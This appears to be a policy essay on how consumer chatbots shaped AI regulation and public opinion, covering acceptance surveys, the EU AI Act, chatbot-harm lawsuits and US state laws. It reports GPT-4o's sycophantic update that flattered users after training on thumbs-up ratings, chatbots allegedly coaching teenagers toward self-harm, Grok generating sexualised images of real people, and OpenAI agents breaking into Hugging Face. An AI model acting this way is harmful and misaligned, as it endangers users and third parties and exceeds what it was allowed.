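GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion word-pieces, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the threshold. The threshold therefore covers models from GPT-4 onwards, although the European Commission may also designate a smaller model, partly on the basis of how many people use it.

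Without ChatGPT, the EU would very likely still have had an AI Act, probably with some duties for general-purpose systems in high-risk uses. A separate chapter for the models themselves, with its own threshold and incident reports, seems much less likely. That chapter may be the clearest case since Pay By Touch of a consumer product changing a law. It also affects serious civilian uses, since a hospital's supplier can now demand documentation from the model's developer, but the act's military exemption applies here too.

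### What remains in force in late 2026

The Italian block lasted four weeks. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. China's rules still apply, although they are officially titled interim measures.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later and can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the chapter began to apply into compliance.

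## Did using chatbots make people accept AI in serious decisions?

ChatGPT could also have affected high-stakes uses without any change in the law, by changing what the public would accept. A common hypothesis is that people who get used to a harmless version of a technology become more willing to see it in serious roles. Someone who gets good recipes from a chatbot may think better of AI in general and object less when a hospital or court uses it. Familiarity could also make people more wary, since someone who has seen a chatbot invent a book title may be less willing to let software diagnose an illness.

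Earlier cases offer little guidance. The dispute over genetically modified food barely increased outright opposition to genetically modified medicines, and the surveys on Face ID did not follow the same people over time.

### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

The best-timed evidence comes from two surveys of adults in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 1,514 people in January and February 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT's release, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both samples were weighted to match the Swiss population by age, gender, language, education and politics.

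Respondents judged how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants for interview, stopping a patient's treatment, and releasing a prisoner. The table averages their answers over all seven.

| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
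| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Most of the change was a rise in outright rejection. On a separate question about how people and AI should divide the work, the share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18 to 26 per cent, while the share who would let AI decide under human supervision fell from 30 to 26 per cent. Few people wanted AI to decide alone in either year (8 per cent, then 7). In 2023, two-thirds of the answers still favoured some combination of human and machine.

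Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four or five of the seven scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Judging by the separate figures for men and women, average acceptance fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for both medical diagnosis and stopping treatment. Average desired human control, on a four-point scale, rose from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans and from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums. Prisoner release, stopping treatment and hiring were the least acceptable uses in both years.

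During the months when chatbots became familiar, the Swiss public became modestly less willing to let AI make serious decisions. This goes against the simplest form of the hypothesis.

### Who changed their minds

University graduates' rating of AI diagnosis hardly changed, from 2.97 to 2.92. The rating fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with only a general education, a group that includes those who finished with a basic apprenticeship. The share of this group who wanted no AI involvement in diagnosis rose from 17.6 to 30.9 per cent. The next table shows how many points lower this group rated each use than graduates did.

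| Decision | Gap in 2022 | Gap in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Insurance premium | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Hiring | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Fake news | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Prisoner release | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Stopping treatment | −0.04 | 0.08 |

Baumann and colleagues conclude that existing inequalities widened during the boom. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each gap has a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of about 0.1, so the standard error of the change between two gaps is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. A gap therefore has to widen by about 0.28 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The loan gap barely reached that threshold, and no other gap did.

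Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly in five scenarios, while men's fell significantly only in the loan scenario. The difference between language regions was more striking. The share who wanted only humans to decide whether to stop a treatment rose from 30 to 56 per cent among French speakers, but only from 28 to 32 per cent among German speakers.

### What can we attribute to ChatGPT?

The before-and-after survey can show that opinion changed between two dates, but not whether ChatGPT caused the change, because there is no comparison group in Switzerland to show what would have happened without it. The survey has only one earlier measurement, so acceptance may already have been falling in 2021. Different people also answered each wave, so the survey can't show which individuals changed their minds.

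In those 17 months, image generators such as Stable Diffusion also appeared, and Swiss newspapers wrote much more about AI. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, which could have made people warier of how banks decide on loans, with or without AI. French and German speakers got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so the gap between them also suggests that something other than the software mattered. Baumann and colleagues suspect differences in media coverage but did not test this.

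Even if ChatGPT's launch did cause the decline, using ChatGPT may not have. By summer 2023, 96 per cent of respondents had heard of it, but only 45 per cent had tried it and 15 per cent used it regularly. The paper does not compare users' answers with those of everyone else. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose acceptance rose by 5 percentage points among the 45 per cent who had tried ChatGPT and fell by 12 points among the rest, who had only heard or read about it. The overall change would be

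0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 12 ≈ −4.4 points.

This is close to the actual fall of 4.3 points in the share who found AI rather or definitely acceptable. The Swiss result is therefore compatible with chatbots making their users more accepting of AI while alarming everyone else, but it is equally compatible with chatbots making their users less accepting.

The definition of AI that respondents read before judging the seven decisions also gave examples such as voice assistants, self-driving cars and face recognition, but not chatbots. So any effect of ChatGPT on their answers would have come from attitudes toward chatbots spreading to other kinds of AI.

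### A hundred uses of AI

In one survey, the AI uses that people had more experience with were generally also the ones they found more acceptable, which seems at first to support the familiarity hypothesis. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 uses, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. Each of 589 Americans rated 12 of them for personal experience, moral qualities and acceptability. The correlation between a use's average experience rating and its average acceptability rating was between 0.68 and 0.73 within each of three groups: personal uses, organisational uses, and ways of treating AI systems themselves. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

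These correlations of 0.68 to 0.73 are strong, but they compare uses rather than people. They pair the average experience of each use with the average acceptance of that same use, such as experience of AI emails with acceptance of AI emails. The hypothesis is that when a person gains experience of one use, such as drafting emails, that person becomes more accepting of another, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The calculation doesn't relate any person's experience of one use to the same person's acceptance of another.

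It is also unclear whether experience with a use of AI makes people accept it or acceptance leads them to try it. People tend to try things they already find acceptable, and companies tend to sell those things. Even if experience never changed anyone's mind, the correlation between experience and acceptance across uses could be close to 1 if people avoided whatever they disliked. For example, nobody outside a few armed forces could have experience of AI that launches missiles, partly because the public has a low opinion of it.

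A common cause could produce the same pattern, because a use with obvious benefits and little risk is likely to be both widely accepted and widely adopted. The researchers found that five perceived qualities of a use (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) predicted 91 per cent of the variation in acceptability. Some of the ratings also show that experience and approval can differ widely.

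| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on nuclear launches | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Deciding on conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 1.27 |
| Surgery by robot with no doctor present | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 2.31 |
| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 1.60 |

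People reported more experience of automated hiring than of AI in drug discovery, but found it much less acceptable.

Other figures in the study do compare people. Those with more general experience of AI accepted the uses they rated somewhat more readily. The correlation was 0.22, which means that differences in experience account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in acceptance. The median correlation between experience of a particular use and acceptance of that use was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. People often have no choice about AI at work or in a call centre, so self-selection should affect the organisational figure less. Still, a single survey cannot show whether the experience or the opinion came first.

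Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses of AI spread, and people's experience with them then makes them more acceptable. They also advise developers to start with clearly beneficial uses, to "build positive associations that generalize to other AI uses". This advice assumes the familiarity hypothesis, which their data do not test.

### Knowing about AI and using it

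In the Dutch study *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) analysed answers from 3,915 members of a representative panel. Respondents rated on seven-point scales whether more automated decision-making in healthcare would be helpful, risky and fairer. The average answers were 4.8 for risky, 3.5 for helpful and 3.1 for fairer, so the public was more inclined to see risk than benefit.

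The researchers measured familiarity by asking how well people knew generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots. They asked separately how often people used a chatbot for health questions. The next table gives standardised effects, adjusted for age, sex and education. An effect of 0.1 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the second. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

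| | Helpful | Risky | Fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Using chatbots for health questions | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Confidence that doctors can recognise AI-made content | 0.12 | not in the model | 0.12 |

People who knew more about AI rated automated medical decisions as more helpful and fairer, but also as riskier. A one standard deviation increase in familiarity with AI was associated with ratings about 0.3 points higher for helpfulness and 0.1 points higher for risk on the seven-point scale. The way familiarity was measured may partly explain the higher risk ratings, since two of the five items covered deepfakes and algorithms, and people who know about those have probably read about the harm they do. But people who used chatbots for health questions saw less risk.

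That last result comes closest to directly supporting the hypothesis, because it links a consumer use to a serious one in the same people. Westerbeek and colleagues think that personal experience may make medical algorithms seem normal, and cite a 2025 study by Isaksen and colleagues on opinions after exposure to ChatGPT as further support. But they also warn that people who already liked the idea of medical AI may have been more willing to ask a chatbot about their health. Such questions were rare, with an average answer of 1.33 on a scale where 1 meant never. Asking about symptoms is also closer to medicine than asking for recipes is, so the result is weak evidence on whether a wholly harmless use would have the same effect.

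None of these questions measured acceptance directly. Someone who finds a technology both helpful and risky may accept or refuse it depending on who is in charge. Confidence in doctors predicted perceived fairness better than familiarity or chatbot use, which suggests that patients judge the hospital's staff as much as its software.

### Support for rules at work, in policing and in war

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A majority in every country favoured regulating AI. One might expect weaker demand for regulation if familiarity had made the public relaxed about AI. However, there was no earlier round of the same survey, so we can't tell whether support had risen or fallen.

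The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random, so that the effect of each feature on their choices can be measured. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, AI in policing and AI in war. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

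The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas, which might suggest that people have one general attitude to AI. If so, attitudes would spill over more easily from chatbots to weapons than they did from modified food to medicines. However, everyone answered questions about all three areas in one sitting, with the same features each time, which may have encouraged consistent answers. Opinions on who should write the rules did differ by area. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI at work, but preferred governments for policing and war. Support for international rules was strongest for war.

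Support for regulation was also higher among people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly, and among more educated people. In Switzerland, more educated people were the most willing to accept AI decisions. The two surveys used different questions in different countries, but together they suggest that people can accept AI and still want strict rules for it. Knowledge may increase people's acceptance of supervised systems but not of unsupervised ones.

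### Attitudes to military AI

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025, including 29 on security and 26 on healthcare. It reports that people tend to support AI that assists human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and become sceptical when it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. Across the studies, people more familiar with AI tended to trust it more, though nearly 60 per cent of the studies relied on surveys and only 12 per cent on survey experiments.

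Support for military AI depends heavily on what the survey question says the AI will do. A Japanese survey in the review found support for AI in disaster prevention and military operations, provided that people kept moral responsibility where society valued it. Eriksson and colleagues asked Americans about AI that decides by itself whether to launch missiles, and found almost complete rejection. Results from medical surveys vary in the same way. In 2020, visitors to an American state fair trusted AI and doctors about equally to make a diagnosis, while an online study the same year found a clear preference for doctors. Biały and colleagues note that the fair visitors' confidence rose when the researchers made the AI sound more capable. Some 88 per cent of these visitors wrongly believed that surgical robots already worked on their own.

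Public approval of AI is also different from how soldiers use it once they have it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The paper compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task for an earlier study.

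The experiment measured two opposite mistakes: relying too much on a machine's advice ("automation bias") and rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine ("algorithm aversion"). Either mistake can kill people. According to the researchers, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

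The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the civilians'. Kahn and colleagues think training in warfare and AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended an American academy and volunteered for a little course credit, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part earlier. Many people of both groups' ages use chatbots, so private use is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

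The paper also gives a reason to doubt that harmless experience with AI prepares people well for using it in serious decisions. It cites earlier research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A chatbot that handles hundreds of easy questions well could therefore make its users both more accepting of AI and less careful with it, which would be a risk in a hospital or an army.

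### How to settle the question

The Dutch data come from the start of a panel study that will interview the same people six times over three years. Later rounds can show whether people who start using chatbots between two interviews change their views of medical AI more than people who do not. This would clearly improve on the Swiss design, but new users may differ from the others in ways that also affect their opinions, such as a new job or an illness.

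An experiment could deal with that. Researchers would recruit people who do not use chatbots and ask them about Baumann's seven decisions. They would then give a random half free access and lessons in using a chatbot for recipes, letters and travel plans, and ask everyone again after six months. The effect of the offer would be

(change in the group with access) − (change in the group without).

News about AI would reach both groups, so the subtraction would remove its influence. Some people would ignore the offer, and some in the other group would start using chatbots anyway. To estimate the effect of using chatbots, the researchers would therefore divide the result by the difference in the share of people using them between the two groups.

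The experiment would need to be large. Suppose regular use raises acceptance of AI diagnosis by 0.25 points on the Swiss five-point scale, and the offer increases regular use by 40 percentage points. The average difference between the groups is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the usual rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect gives

n ≈ 16 × (1.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 2,300 people in each group.

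Adjusting for each person's first answers would roughly halve this, if first and second answers have a correlation of about 0.7. A third group could use a chatbot that makes visible mistakes, to test whether errors in trivial tasks make people more cautious about serious ones. Measuring behaviour as well as opinion would also help. For instance, the study could record whether participants follow wrong advice from a simulated diagnostic system.

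It may be too late to do this with typical adults. Nearly half of the Swiss respondents had already tried ChatGPT by 2023, and people who still avoid chatbots are probably unusual. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a few weeks, as economists once did with Facebook, although stopping may not simply reverse the effects of starting.

Neither experiment would measure how news about ChatGPT's launch affected opinion, which may account for most of the change in Switzerland. Measuring that effect would require a country that got ChatGPT much later than its neighbours. Italy's 2023 block doesn't provide this comparison, because it lasted only four weeks and Italians could read about ChatGPT throughout.

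## Harm to chatbot users and the laws that followed, 2024–2026

American state legislators acted in response to lawsuits over individual deaths, without waiting for better studies of opinion. In these lawsuits, families blamed chatbots that their children had used at home.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google that October. The defendants settled her case and others in January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. No court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

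Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI denies responsibility. A California State Senate press release about a law in his name presents the coaching allegation as fact. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

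These families had a kind of evidence that customers of the shoe-shop X-ray machines never had. A chatbot leaves a transcript, which records exposure much as radium in a dial painter's bones did. It does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is

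0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful. The figure is a good reason for safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI has admitted a different fault, which researchers call sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

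OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. As with Bing's chatbot in 2023, the developer had some warning before the public found the problem, and could fix it quickly because it ran the model on its own computers.

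Several lawsuits claim that GPT-4o's manner caused deaths, which the admission does not prove. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and cited at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Ten months later, New York explicitly banned sycophancy towards children.

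### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations, and Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature.

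President Trump signed the main American ban, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025, before this scandal. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Those who campaigned for the law included teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. In Britain, Parliament had already made it an offence to create these images, and the Grok affair prompted ministers to bring the offence into force. In both countries the harm came from consumer tools, but the bans cover what people do with pictures and hardly apply to AI in hospitals or armies.

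### The first companion laws

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots as part of its 2025 budget. *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, describes the law's main duties, which took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. They must also remind users at the start of a session, and every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a person. In a New York State Senate document, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who first proposed the law, cited recent news stories about harm as one reason for it.

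California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, has similar aims. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, individuals can sue under SB 243, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. Both states define an AI companion by its social role. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, and California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. A hospital chatbot that answers questions about medicines would probably fall outside both definitions.

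On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaced California's rules for children with much stricter ones. Legislators called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and his mother spoke at the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that, by default, a child may use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. Operators must assess the risks to children before launch and pay for independent audits. Most duties start in July 2027, and existing services have until January 2029 for the first audit.

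Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child. The rule exempts chatbots designed for that purpose and regulated both by the Food and Drug Administration and under HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. Unlike New York's legislators, California's addressed medicine explicitly.

### What New York's S9051B covers

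Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface, spoken or written, that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It keeps the older definition of a companion only as one example of such a system. The law clearly covers ChatGPT and most tutoring and advice services built on similar models.

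The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. With a user under 18, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- present personal opinions, make emotional appeals, or flatter the user
- ask about the user's feelings beyond what a direct answer requires
- use what the user told it about health or personal matters more than 12 hours ago, or in an earlier session
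- encourage secrecy, isolation, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse, or produce sexual material.

The remaining items cover deceiving users about whether the system is a machine and trying to keep them engaged at the expense of safety. The attorney general may add other features that simulate a relationship.

Adults are affected too, because an operator must check a user's age before offering these features and cannot rely on the user's own claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

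The three exemptions cover customer service; efficiency, research or technical assistance; and a business's internal use. The first two apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else. None of the three mentions health or education.

### A hospital chatbot under the law

In The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), lawyers advise health companies to check whether their products are covered, and mention mental-health companions, virtual counselling and tools that paediatricians use. Coverage can be hard to determine, as in the hypothetical case of a hospital that offers teenagers with diabetes a chatbot to help them between appointments.

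The chatbot could not present itself as part of the patient's care team, since that would imply a professional relationship. If a patient reported dizziness on Monday, the chatbot could not use that report on Wednesday. It might still be able to use last month's blood test, because the restriction covers only information "acquired from the user" and the result came from a laboratory. It also could not ask unprompted how the patient was coping, which doctors may want to know because depression is common among people with diabetes.

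A system that only books appointments probably falls under the exemption for customer service, and one that drafts notes for doctors falls under the exemption for internal use. The diabetes chatbot fits neither. It might qualify as "technical assistance", but that would stretch the phrase.

A hospital could be more exposed than OpenAI. The law defines a protected minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. The Legal 500 suggests that an operator with a proper age check might escape liability for a child who gets past it. A hospital has its patients' dates of birth, so it could hardly claim not to know which of them are minors. If a court counted one violation for each of 1,000 young patients, the maximum penalty would be $25 million.

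The lawyers' reading follows naturally from the text, though no court has yet interpreted the law and law firms have a commercial reason to warn clients about it. The attorney general may never pursue a careful hospital, and could issue rules that make its position clearer. The law does not cover most tools that doctors use themselves, so within medical AI it mainly affects chatbots that talk directly to patients.

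New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez announced the bill as a response to "tragic outcomes" from companion chatbots. She worked on it with the attorney general's office and the child-safety group Common Sense Media, according to the State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The Indian Express reports that Adam Raine's parents met several lawmakers to press for such protections.

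Without those deaths, New York might still have regulated health chatbots, but probably in another way. A separate bill, S7263A, still pending in the state Senate in November 2026, would stop chatbots from impersonating doctors, therapists and other licensed professionals to users of any age. It addresses a problem specific to medicine and would not limit a chatbot's memory. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, doubts that this approach would do much to curb unlicensed advice and expects it mainly to produce more lawsuits. The consumer cases led to a rule against emotional dependence that may also govern medical products in which memory and personal questions are useful.

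### Arguments for and against the chatbot laws

Legislators heard a version of the health objection before they passed S9051B. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written for New York employers, warned that an earlier draft would stop mental-health tools from asking "How are you feeling?" It also objected to banning chatbots from using "I" and "me" and to letting individuals sue. Legislators dropped the ban and the right to sue from the final text but kept the broad definition and the 12-hour limit.

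Other critics focus on age checks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a need for rules, but argues that states are copying methods that failed with social media. She proposes that parents mark a device as a child's once, so that apps can recognise it without collecting identity documents from everyone. She also thinks legislators are making sycophancy a scapegoat. The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, called the law's wording vague and feared that it would cut children off from useful tools.

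The charge of vagueness has some force, and it doesn't come only from industry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that several categories are broad or undefined. For example, when a tutoring program tells a child she did well, the praise might be feedback or flattery.

Child-safety groups reply that reminders and crisis referrals do not change the dangerous design. Hochul's office cited Common Sense Media research finding that 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. OpenAI counters that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, mostly on learning or other productive tasks. That average is weak evidence of safety because it can hide heavy use. If 99 teenagers each used ChatGPT for 10 minutes and one used it for five hours, the average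 would still be about 13 minutes.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it preserved teenagers' access to useful tools, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators reduced its compliance duties, and a start-up group complained that small firms would bear disproportionate costs, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state bills to exempt some of their key products, so a company's support for a bill is a poor guide to how strict the bill is.

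### Laws on catastrophic risk

California and New York also have laws meant to prevent much larger disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns catastrophic risk. The next table compares SB 53 with the two strictest chatbot laws.

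| | New York's S9051B | California's Adam's Law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers users an AI system for ongoing conversation | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Emotional dependence, self-harm and sexual content among under-18s | Similar | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage |
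| Main duties | Check ages; withhold unsafe features from minors | Assess risks; give parents controls; pay for audits | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| Notable exemptions | Customer service, narrow research and technical tools, internal use | Similar, plus video games | Lawful activity of the federal government |
| Who can sue over a breach | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and, for some breaches, harmed children | Mainly the attorney general |

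The RAISE Act resembles SB 53. It requires developers to have safety plans and to report threatening incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The two kinds of law hardly overlap. A teenager's suicide is far below SB 53's threshold, and a model could help someone design a pathogen without breaching New York's chatbot law, S9051B. A small start-up's chatbot can fall under S9051B while its developer has no obligations under SB 53. SB 53 also exempts lawful federal activity, so it does not treat the armed forces' lawful use of a model as a catastrophic risk, however deadly that use is.

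### Did the user-harm cases help these laws pass?

The dates suggest that the lawsuits did not start the push for frontier AI laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in August 2024, two months before Setzer's mother sued. Newsom vetoed it and appointed experts, whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that same month, before the Raines sued OpenAI. The debates over these bills were about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

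Consumer chatbots may have had an earlier, indirect effect on SB 53. The law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as President Biden's 2023 executive order, and ChatGPT had probably hastened that order's reporting requirements. This effect would have come from ChatGPT's popularity and apparent power, not from the harm it may have done to users.

The same politicians often work on both chatbot safety and broader AI regulation. Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and the chatbot bill in New York's Assembly. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan co-wrote Adam's Law and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. This overlap shows a shared interest, but it doesn't show that one bill helped another pass. If child-safety audits create steady work for independent auditors, some of them may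 acquire skills that states can later use to check the most dangerous models.

Some influence may also have gone the other way, from concern about catastrophic risk to laws on chatbots. The Associated Press reported that Governor Hochul signed S9051B amid growing warnings about AI's existential risks. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes the state's 2026 session as a shift from regulating developers to regulating particular uses, and New York had already passed its law on catastrophic risk by then.

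The best evidence that concern for users helped laws on catastrophic risk is the defeat of a 2025 proposal in Congress. Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for up to ten years, which could have blocked both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise she had negotiated, partly because she feared for state laws that protect children online. On 1 July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. However, much of the concern for children was about social media, and many governors and state attorneys general opposed the measure for other reasons.

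### Eight states sue OpenAI

A lawsuit can combine the two subjects more easily than a statute can. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts. Seven are Republicans, from Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and Arizona's is a Democrat. Florida had sued in June.

The states suing OpenAI accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, they allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the alleged incidents may have happened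 before then. Common Sense Media has found that some of the new protections do not work as intended. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suits also cover events that did not involve ordinary users. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding answers about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Ten weeks later, she was among those who sued over ChatGPT. The states that sued want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Arkansas also seeks limits on advanced AI testing, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

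A judge seems unlikely to grant that request, which would use a law against misleading customers to restrict frontier research. Courts usually match an order to the harm that a plaintiff has proved, and it would be hard to show that protecting a teenager in Iowa from bad advice requires a ban on self-improving models. A settlement is more plausible, and OpenAI could agree to terms that no court would impose. Even then, the Hugging Face attack would be much of the reason for any limits on research.

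### Federal action

The Take It Down Act is still the main federal law prompted by harm from consumer AI. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. A month later, senators of both parties introduced a bill to keep minors away from these chatbots, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and privacy controls. In late October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

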